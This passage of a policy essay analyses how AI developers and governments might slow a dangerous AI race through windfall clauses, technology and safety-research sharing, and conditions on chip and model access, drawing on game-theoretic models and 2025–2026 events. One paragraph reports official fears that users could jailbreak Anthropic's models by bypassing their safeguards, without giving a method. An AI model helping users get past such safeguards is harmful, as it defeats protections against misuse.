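In the last row, the leader gives away more than half its prize and still gains, because it no longer has a one-in-two chance of losing everything. The second row is closer to what O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. Under their schedule, a company whose profits reach 2% of GWP gives away about 10% of them, which barely reduces the danger here. The schedule's top rate is 50%, so no company could owe the 56% in the last row. A clause designed to pay for the damage AI does to jobs would have to be several times larger to have much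 effect on a race.

The result also depends on companies caring about the good causes. If *d* is 1, the leader's safety stays at Δ/*e* however large the pledge. Taking half of the winner's prize halves both what a company gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster, so the company takes the same risks as before. The pledge reduces risk-taking only because the loser also benefits from the money.

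Companies that care only about profit would respond better if the winner paid the loser directly. Two such companies have an enmity of 1, so a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of only 0.3. If the winner had to hand the loser 40% of the prize, the follower would hold back until the leader's safety reached 0.9, and the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.3 to 0.54. But paying a competitor would bring back the antitrust risk that a charitable pledge avoids.

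### When companies would sign

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. Then no company has to bind itself alone, and each only has to decide whether it would do better with everyone bound or no one bound.

If companies sign before anyone knows who is ahead, only a pledge of the entire prize guarantees complete safety, because two of them could turn out to be almost level. They would accept that pledge if *d* were no greater than 1 minus their average payoff in a race without a clause. With two companies, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster in that race is 23% and the average payoff is 0.58, so they sign if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five companies the risk is 45%, and 33 cents is enough because companies gain more by ending a more dangerous race.

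Once the companies know their positions, a smaller pledge is enough. They can find a clause that guarantees complete safety and suits them all if *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. That limit never falls below 0.5, and in the example with a lead of 0.3 it is 0.67. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause has no reason to sign. Companies that signed early would usually prefer to keep the clause, although the leader would want to shrink it. This is part of the case for pledging before anyone knows who will win.

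Bova and colleagues make several assumptions that favour the clause: there is one winner, each company chooses its level of safety once, a disaster ruins all companies equally, and everyone believes the promise. They also assume, rather than measure, how much a company values donated money. A company would probably value the donations more if it could choose the causes, but the public might then doubt that the money was being spent fairly.

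Requiring every competitor to sign also creates a practical difficulty, because one holdout can block the arrangement. Even if every American company agreed, a Chinese developer could refuse.

### Pledges with and without conditions

A company that has signed a windfall clause must pay regardless of what its rivals have done. The money may make rivals less desperate to win, but the company cannot withhold it from one that rejects safety limits, which can do harm in a negotiation.

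In the earlier bargaining example, racing gives the leader 49 and the follower 21, while an agreement that locks in the leader's position gives them 81 and 9. Suppose the leader offers the follower 15% of its winnings if the follower signs. The offer adds about 12.2 to the follower's 9, and the total of 21.2 is slightly more than the follower gets from racing, so it accepts. If the leader has already promised the 15% unconditionally, the follower also collects it when the leader wins a race. Racing is then worth 28.4 to the follower and the agreement is still worth 21.2, so it refuses. Unless the pledge makes the race much safer, the leader gives up part of its winnings without getting an agreement.

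Conditional sharing has precedents, among them the Montreal Protocol's fund, which helps developing countries pay for giving up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things that countries and companies could share:

- the resources needed to develop AI, such as chips, data and expertise;
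- access to finished AI systems;
- money, whether from company profits or from taxes.

Some supporters of sharing AI's benefits want poorer countries to grow faster, or to depend less on foreign technology. Others have strategic motives. A government at the frontier of AI could reserve benefits for countries that join a safety agreement, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons. It could also promise part of its gains to countries that might otherwise start risky programmes of their own, so that they would lose less by falling behind.

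Money suits this purpose better than technology in some ways. The recipient can spend it on whatever it needs most, and although money can buy chips, it does not directly improve the recipient's AI models. But governments would find it politically difficult to provide the money. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues mention an alternative in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally.

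Conditions make an offer less attractive to the country receiving it. The leader might withdraw the benefits after the recipient comes to rely on them, or use them to extract unrelated concessions. A recipient that agrees not to build competing models gives up its best protection against this. Someone also has to check that the recipient is observing the limits. Conditions make little sense for poor countries with no frontier AI programme to restrain, so a leader could reasonably help them unconditionally and keep conditional offers for its rivals.

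### Shareholders and loopholes

Directors of an ordinary company must act in its interest, and shareholders might ask how giving away hundreds of billions of dollars does that. Courts in Delaware, where many large American corporations are registered, usually defer to directors' business judgment. But they expect charitable gifts to be reasonable in size, and use the tax code's deduction limit of 10% of annual taxable income as a guide.

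O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been an absurd salary for a company valued at $100 million earlier in 2005, but nobody knew what the options would be worth when Facebook granted them.

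The argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If the payments of $488.12 billion a year began ten years after signing, and the company had a 20% chance of owing them, the cost by the same calculation would be about $340 billion instead of $649 million. A board would struggle to defend spending that much on goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that the companies most likely to win have the least reason to sign. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, could more easily justify the expense.

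Investors might also prefer a competitor that has made no pledge. To address this, the company could give the distributor non-voting shares and sell new investors preferred shares, which have an earlier claim on the profits. This would make it easier to raise capital, but each earlier claim would leave less for everyone else.

With trillions of dollars at stake, signatories would also have a strong incentive to look for loopholes, and careful drafting could close some of them. A company could not hide profits in a subsidiary if the clause counted the earnings of the whole group. It could not legally pay the money out as dividends before paying what it owed under the clause, because the law treats that obligation as a debt. If it sold its AI to a company not bound by the clause, the sale price would count as profit.

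Heavy spending is harder to deal with, because a developer that puts all its revenue into new data centres may report no profit while becoming more powerful every year. The clause could instead tie payments to the company's stock-market value, which managers cannot push down without angering shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

### When the money comes late, or money is not the point

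A company that slows down loses revenue at once, while a share of someone else's windfall may be many years away. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 due in ten years is worth less than $40 today, and the follower must also allow for the possibility that the leader never earns a windfall. (A rich and powerful winner might also refuse to pay.)

The danger may arrive before the profits do. Bova and colleagues treat the prize and the disaster as two possible results of the same breakthrough, but the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears could strike before any developer earned 1% of GWP. A leader could partly address this by giving the follower shares when it signs, and more for each year in which inspectors confirm that it kept to the limits. Shares have value today because investors already pay for profits they expect later.

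Governments are harder to satisfy with a share of the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause distributes the wealth from advanced AI but leaves control of the AI in private hands. Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than companies to future research, but in their model a government that wants military power and cares little for money would have a *d* close to 1, so even a large pledge would hardly change its behaviour.

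A company's promise to share a windfall with foreigners also depends on its own government, which could tax the money first. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) see US-China rivalry as a major influence on how AI's benefits spread.

Money still has some value in such a negotiation. If Chan is right about Beijing's economic aims, Beijing should find a share of the wealth appealing. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might share benefits with competitors to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They expect this to be politically harder than sharing with friendly countries. A government asked to give up its own frontier programme would probably also want security guarantees, or a say in how the leader used its most powerful systems.

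### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

Companies have sometimes kept modest promises to share their profits. When Google went public in 2004, it said it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to a charitable foundation, and it followed through the next year. Companies have also offered money after a windfall became embarrassing. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a large cheque for social welfare in 1946. The governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

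OpenAI made a far more ambitious promise in 2019, when it created a for-profit company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. According to Dennis and colleagues, by early 2025 OpenAI was planning to abandon this structure to attract investors. They add that no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure requiring it to distribute profits above a set threshold.

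OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does fairly well, but much worse if there is an enormous windfall, which is the case the cap was meant for. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all of it subject to the 100-fold cap, so that they could receive at most $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but its 26% stake gives it $130 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but the stake gives it $1.3 trillion, leaving aside its right to extra shares.

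The cap probably did little to ease competition between developers even while it lasted. Profits above the cap would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit, and competitors had no particular reason to value that. The cap also did not depend on what competitors did, so they had nothing to gain from it by slowing down.

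## Does sharing technology or safety research make a follower stop racing?

A government that would not stop its AI research for a share of a rival's profits might stop for some of the rival's technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the follower stops its own research and the leader shares some of its discoveries in return. They work out when such a deal could last with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building bombs.

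### How the exchange works

In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery at the frontier could be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, with a lasting benefit for the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

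Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the follower starts researching, the deal ends for good and both are free to race. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, research costs 1 per period and yields a discovery 40% of the time. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each state's research also causes accidents that reduce each side's payoff by 0.25 per period on average. A follower that accepts the deal receives discoveries as quickly, on average, as it would have made them, and avoids 1.25 per period in research costs and accident losses, but it gives up its chance of reaching the breakthrough first.

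By handing over one discovery, the leader lowers its own payoff by 0.45 in every later period, a loss worth about 8.6 today if each period's payoff counts for 5% less than the last. The accidents it avoids by keeping the follower out of the race are worth less than 3. The leader will therefore share only if the follower has a real chance of winning the breakthrough, which adds 1 per period to the winner's payoff and subtracts 4 from the loser's.

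With these numbers, the deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower that is one behind would rather race, and a leader that is three or more ahead would rather stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap because the leader would not keep it, even though the follower would accept it.

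The effect disappears when ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a follower far enough behind then stays out of the race, sometimes without being given anything. When they are worth a great deal, no gap between leader and follower makes both cooperate. Nobody can measure real AI research in the model's units, so Washington can't use the model to judge whether a lead of four to nine months is too long, too short or about right.

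### Why knowledge can succeed where money fails

If the leader paid the follower to stay out of the race, the gap between them would grow. Eventually the follower would be too far behind to threaten a return, and the leader could stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would start racing before that point, and a leader that foresaw *that* would stop paying earlier still, so the deal could unravel before it began. A single large payment fails for a simpler reason, which is that the follower can take the money and carry on. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, and this gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. (Stafford and Trager also find cases in which payments work and sharing does not.)

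The drawback is that a follower close enough to hold the leader to its promise is also close enough to win. If the leader in the example shares so much that its lead shrinks from two discoveries to one, the follower will prefer to race, and the leader will have helped a rival get closer without gaining its restraint.

A follower might also accept the leader's discoveries while doing research in secret. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can survive even when the leader cannot inspect the follower, if the decisive breakthrough is probably a long way off or if accidents are frequent or severe. A government that expects the breakthrough within a few years has more to gain by cheating.

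The deal also restrains only the follower. The leader continues towards the breakthrough at full speed, so slowing both sides would require a further promise from the leader. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two frontier companies, the follower by contrast always races, while the leader moves some distance ahead of what safety research can support and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. Sharing capability methods in that situation would help the rival catch up sooner and so shorten the pause.

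### The nuclear bargain

The precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added terms on civilian technology. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, while Article III requires those without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections.

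Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. Some countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to prefer help with nuclear energy. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Civilian help does not fully explain the gap, because many of the others rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Dane Swango, a scholar whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the treaty was not a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced the bomb and was willing to help some that did not join the treaty.

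Some studies suggest that civilian nuclear help increased the risk of proliferation, because countries that received it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements. This evidence is a reason not to share technology unconditionally, although countries that already wanted a bomb may also have been the keenest to ask for reactors.

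IAEA inspectors have been good at tracking the nuclear material that countries declare, but weaker at finding what they hide. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on governing solar geoengineering, traces the worrying cases mostly to governments that refused inspectors access, not to faulty measurements. The agency cannot punish countries itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that its board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, which decides on sanctions or military action. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, concedes in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the regime failed to stop several countries from getting nuclear weapons, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

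The treaty's members still disagree about the bargain. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that their 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after regional disputes had caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

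*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes similar institutions for AI and lists three common criticisms of the analogy: governments disagree about the risks of frontier AI, software is intangible, and the IAEA itself has failed. The intangibility of software is the most serious criticism for a leader considering sharing. A country with a nuclear power station still needs uranium or plutonium to make a bomb, but a better way to train AI models works for both civilian and military models, and the recipient can copy it without limit. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) bases its proposed treaty on compute partly because compute is a physical resource that governments can detect and count.

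### Three things a leader could share

A leader could let the follower use a finished model, or teach the follower how to make AI safer or more capable.

| What the leader shares | Reduces the follower's risk | Speeds the follower up | Can be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a finished model | Only if the follower stops building its own | Somewhat | At once |
| Methods for making AI safe | The most, if the follower applies them | Hardly at all to a lot, depending on the method | No |
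| Methods for making AI capable | A little | The most | No |

Letting the follower use a model suits the leader best, because the leader keeps the model on its own computers and can end access at any time. The follower gets the benefits of advanced AI without the risks of developing it. But if the follower continues its own programme, it can use the model for research or distillation, and the leader can't take back what the follower has learned. If the follower closes its programme, it can no longer threaten to resume the race, so it would want more than access, whatever conditions the leader attached.

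In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader offers the follower capability methods in exchange for restraint. These methods make the follower a little safer, because the leader has already tested them and the follower need not repeat the leader's mistakes. The leader cannot take back a method it has shared, but it can stop sharing new ones. Stafford and Trager suggest that it might share all its research up to a certain date. This would limit the damage if the deal failed, but old research gives the follower little reason to agree if it has already learned the methods through diffusion, their spread through papers, staff, copying or theft.

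Safety methods reduce the danger most directly, but a leader can trade them for restraint only if the follower is worried about its own AI. A follower that thinks its models are safe enough will not agree to stop racing in return for them, though it may accept them if they are offered without conditions.

### Which safety research could rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far cooperation in each of four research areas would create four kinds of risk.

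| Area | Advances AI capabilities generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

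Protocols are agreed procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident. They mostly contain what both sides already know, although governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States and China would need a shared definition of an AI incident for their proposed hotline, which would cover threats to national security.

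Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. A rival that helped design a verification method could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. To find the limit of a model's abilities, testers look for ways to draw out its best performance, and the same methods can also make the model more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for skill at cyberattacks may also reveal national secrets, though tests for false or biased answers need not. Even American companies find joint testing difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue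 on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

Infrastructure covers shared software and computers. A rival could use a joint computing centre to build dangerous systems, though its partners would be more likely to notice than if it used its own computers.

These ratings are expert judgements and cover only part of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues did not rate methods for training a model to act as its developers intend, which a careless follower may need most. Protocols and verification, the two areas they find most suitable, would help rivals write and police an agreement but would do less to make either side's models safer.

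In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) reaches similar conclusions about sharing between the British and American AI safety institutes and their foreign partners. Thurnherr recommends sharing standards and incident definitions by default, deciding case by case on detailed evaluation methods, and withholding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and algorithmic secrets. Thurnherr also worked on the study of rivals, so the two papers are not independent.

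### When safety methods also improve capability

The main objection to sharing more than this is that many safety methods also make AI more capable. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers and much better at following instructions. As Thurnherr points out, safer systems are more reliable, so researchers cannot neatly separate safety work from capability work.

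Supporters of sharing reply that a careless follower endangers the leader too. The United States accepted this argument in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the precedent to AI and argues that if one state solved the alignment problem and shared its solution, others would probably adopt it.

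The leader has to compare the danger it removes with the lead it gives up. In the earlier bargaining example, racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and is worth 49 to the leader and 21 to the follower. Suppose sharing a safety method cuts the risk to 25% but also helps the follower compete, so that the leader's chance of winning falls from 70% to 68%. Racing is now worth 51 to the leader and 24 to the follower, so both gain even without an agreement. But if the follower responds by taking more risks, and the risk of catastrophe falls only to 28%, racing is worth just under 49 to the leader, slightly less than if it hadn't shared the method.

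*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose when to deploy a risky technology and how powerful a version to use. Making a powerful version safer can tempt a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have chosen a weaker one, and the total risk may rise. This is less likely between bitter enemies, who are more willing to use the powerful version even without the safety improvement.

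The same model suggests that a capable, hostile follower is most dangerous when it is somewhat behind, because it can win only by cutting corners. Helping it catch up can then make the race safer. If the two sides are less hostile, or the follower is too weak to win even by cutting corners, catching up makes the race more dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, because participants who were behind in its race game were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponents had just done, so a leader that wants a careful follower may have to be visibly careful itself.

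## Can access to chips and models be made conditional on safety standards?

A leader that will not teach a follower its methods can still sell it chips or access to a finished model, and can attach conditions to the sale. The buyer might have to test its models for dangerous abilities, admit inspectors or stay below a limit on training. Researchers have designed schemes to spread safety standards around the world this way. Governments have also attached conditions to their sales, but have mostly asked for protection against theft, or for money.

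### Why chips are a usable lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Governments can detect and count chips, and sellers can withhold them, but nobody can withhold an algorithm once it has been published.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, July 2024) estimated that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. The United States therefore cannot control access to chips alone. If the Netherlands or Japan sold its chipmaking equipment freely, an American embargo would be much less effective.

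The chips are also expensive. One Nvidia H100 costs around $30,000, so a cluster of 100,000 costs about $3 billion before the buyer pays for a building or electricity. Few customers place orders that large, which makes the trade easier to monitor.

Buyers also have to keep buying chips to maintain their share of the world's total. Suppose a country owns 10% of the world's AI chips when its suppliers cut it off, and the total doubles every year. Its share falls to 5% after one year and 2.5% after two, even if none of its chips breaks down. If the total grew by only 20% a year, the country would still have almost 7% after two years. An embargo therefore puts more pressure on a country when the total grows quickly, but the pressure builds slowly, so a follower that expects the race to end within months has little to fear from an embargo that starts today.

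### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to tie trade in AI to safety regulation. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries regulate their own developers and agree with other governments on minimum standards.
2. They set up an International AI Organization, which certifies countries, not companies. It checks that a country has adopted the standards and is able to enforce them.
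3. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. Members may also stop exporting specialised chips and AI models to uncertified countries.
5. After a period of notice, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step is optional, but it addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator usually harms the punisher too, so each member hopes that another will do it. If every member's law already contains the restrictions, a violator automatically loses its trade unless the members act together to spare it.

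Under one version of the standards, each country would license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not serve an unlicensed developer. Trager and colleagues suggested a compute threshold of 10^24 operations, which they expected to adjust. Leading developers now exceed it many times over.

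Whether a country joins depends on how many others have joined. Suppose its AI trade is worth 20 a year and meeting the standards would cost it 6. If members account for a quarter of that trade, staying out costs it only 5, so it stays out. At 40%, staying out costs 8, so it joins, and the next country faces a larger bloc. With these numbers, the scheme starts to spread once members make up 30% of the market. It can also collapse. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of one key market could bring down the mandatory trade restrictions and perhaps the whole agreement.

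Civil aviation already makes market access conditional on safety standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and can ban airlines from countries that don't from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects. But this may be partly because governments attach trade penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

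Certifying countries protects commercial secrets, because each government inspects its own companies and the international body examines only the government's work. But it also means that the government inspecting a national champion is the one that most wants it to succeed. The scheme excludes military AI, on the view that arms control will be slower and harder. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips more easily than they can tell which country's model helped design a product.

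### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who also led the work on the windfall clause, wants the United States and its allies to use their hold on the supply chain in a similar way, but to give more in return. Under his proposal, Chips for Peace, members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI developed or deployed on their territory under common safety standards aimed at catastrophic risks. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. And all members would work together, using export controls and other means, to prevent non-members from obtaining high-risk systems.

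Sharing benefits compensates members for the cost of regulation, and the controls stop an outsider from using laxer rules to attract developers. The benefits might be subsidised use of models, computing capacity to run them, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash. Experts from a central organisation would review members' compliance, members would assess one another, and their intelligence services would look for violations that both reviews had missed. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

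The benefits have to be generous enough to attract members, but members must not be able to leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights. O'Keefe thinks the plan's success may depend on solving this design problem. Subsidised use of a model that stays on the leader's computers would work, because the leader could cut off access to a member that left. A gift of chips would not, because the leader couldn't take them back, though poorer countries may want chips for that very reason.

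O'Keefe names other difficulties. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so withholding them does more collateral damage. Nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost. The plan also works best while private companies build most frontier AI, since governments would find it harder to accept limits on their own projects. *Chips for Peace* leaves open whether China could join, but warns that the agreement would be badly weakened if China built its own chip industry and stayed out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* contains a stricter version, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries without certified regulation could not import any advanced chips.

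### What Washington has asked of chip buyers

The American government came closest to a worldwide system of conditions in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* says the framework began with a licence requirement for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. It then used exceptions and quotas to divide countries into the three groups that the Carnegie Endowment identifies.

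| Group | Advanced chips it could import | Route to more |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Almost unlimited | Not needed |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 each through 2027 | An agreement with Washington could double the quota, and approved data-centre operators could import more outside it |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | None | None |

To win approval, an operator had to meet American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and the vetting of staff. A US company approved to build worldwide had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. All these conditions served to prevent theft and diversion and keep most of the world's compute in the United States and friendly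 countries. A buyer did not have to show that it tested its own models for dangerous abilities. Still, the framework had the mechanisms that a safety condition would need: approved operators, regular reports and a quota that grew with cooperation.

The framework never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to start, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and American allies. BIS formally rescinded most of the framework only in November 2026, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

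Deals with individual governments took its place. That same week in May, Trump visited the Gulf and announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules with American ones, to guard against diversion of the technology, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Gulf states therefore gained access to chips in exchange for security commitments and investment. They were well placed to promise more, since they wanted the chips badly and had no frontier developer of their own to protect.

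The main condition on chip sales to China was a payment to the US government. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling China two weaker chips, the H20 and the MI308. A later arrangement for the stronger H200 raised the share to 25%. In January 2026 BIS added terms to the H200 sales. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, Chinese buyers could receive no more than half as many as American customers, and sellers had to show that the buyer had procedures to prevent military use. These terms protected American supply and security but did not limit what a Chinese developer could train.

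Charging a fee also weakens a government's threat to stop sales. If Nvidia sold $20 billion of H200s to China in a year, the US Treasury would collect $5 billion, which it would lose by cutting China off. A safety condition has the opposite effect, because the government gets nothing from a buyer that ignores it.

### Who may use the strongest models

Companies were the first to restrict access to frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners a preview of Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. The condition on access did concern safety, because it let defenders repair their systems before attackers had equally strong tools. But the partners only had to be trustworthy users, and did not have to restrain any AI development of their own.

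That June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners three days earlier. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

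Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models by bypassing their safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, and the jailbreaking technique had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for issuing the order without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold of danger.

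The government lifted the order about two weeks later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. So control over access did produce safety commitments, but they came from an American company. Foreign governments could not regain access by improving their own standards, because the order excluded people by nationality rather than conduct.

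Later releases followed the same pattern. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and by 8 July it had permission for a broad launch. That month, sources told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, although *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied that the administration approves releases. The administration completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that this amounts to licensing without authority from Congress. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models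 with other governments. If Washington wanted to offer access in return for meeting safety standards, it would have to let foreign governments read the standards.

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure. Other technologies would need a licence. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) emphasises the effect on Chinese companies expanding abroad.

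China's proposed export controls would cover restricted models that a company installs overseas but not models that foreigners use over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, but the main purpose is to keep valuable technology in China. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that the revision is routine and not directed at any particular country. The draft does not offer access to countries that adopt safety standards, though a licensing system would let Beijing do so later.

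### Ways around the conditions

Open-weight models are the simplest way around a condition on access. A government that cannot use an American model can download a Chinese one instead. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that American limits on new models could cause American companies to lose foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Chinese open models may become harder to obtain, however. Trivium China Podcast describes Beijing as moving to restrict their spread abroad, just as Washington moves to restrict their entry into the United States.

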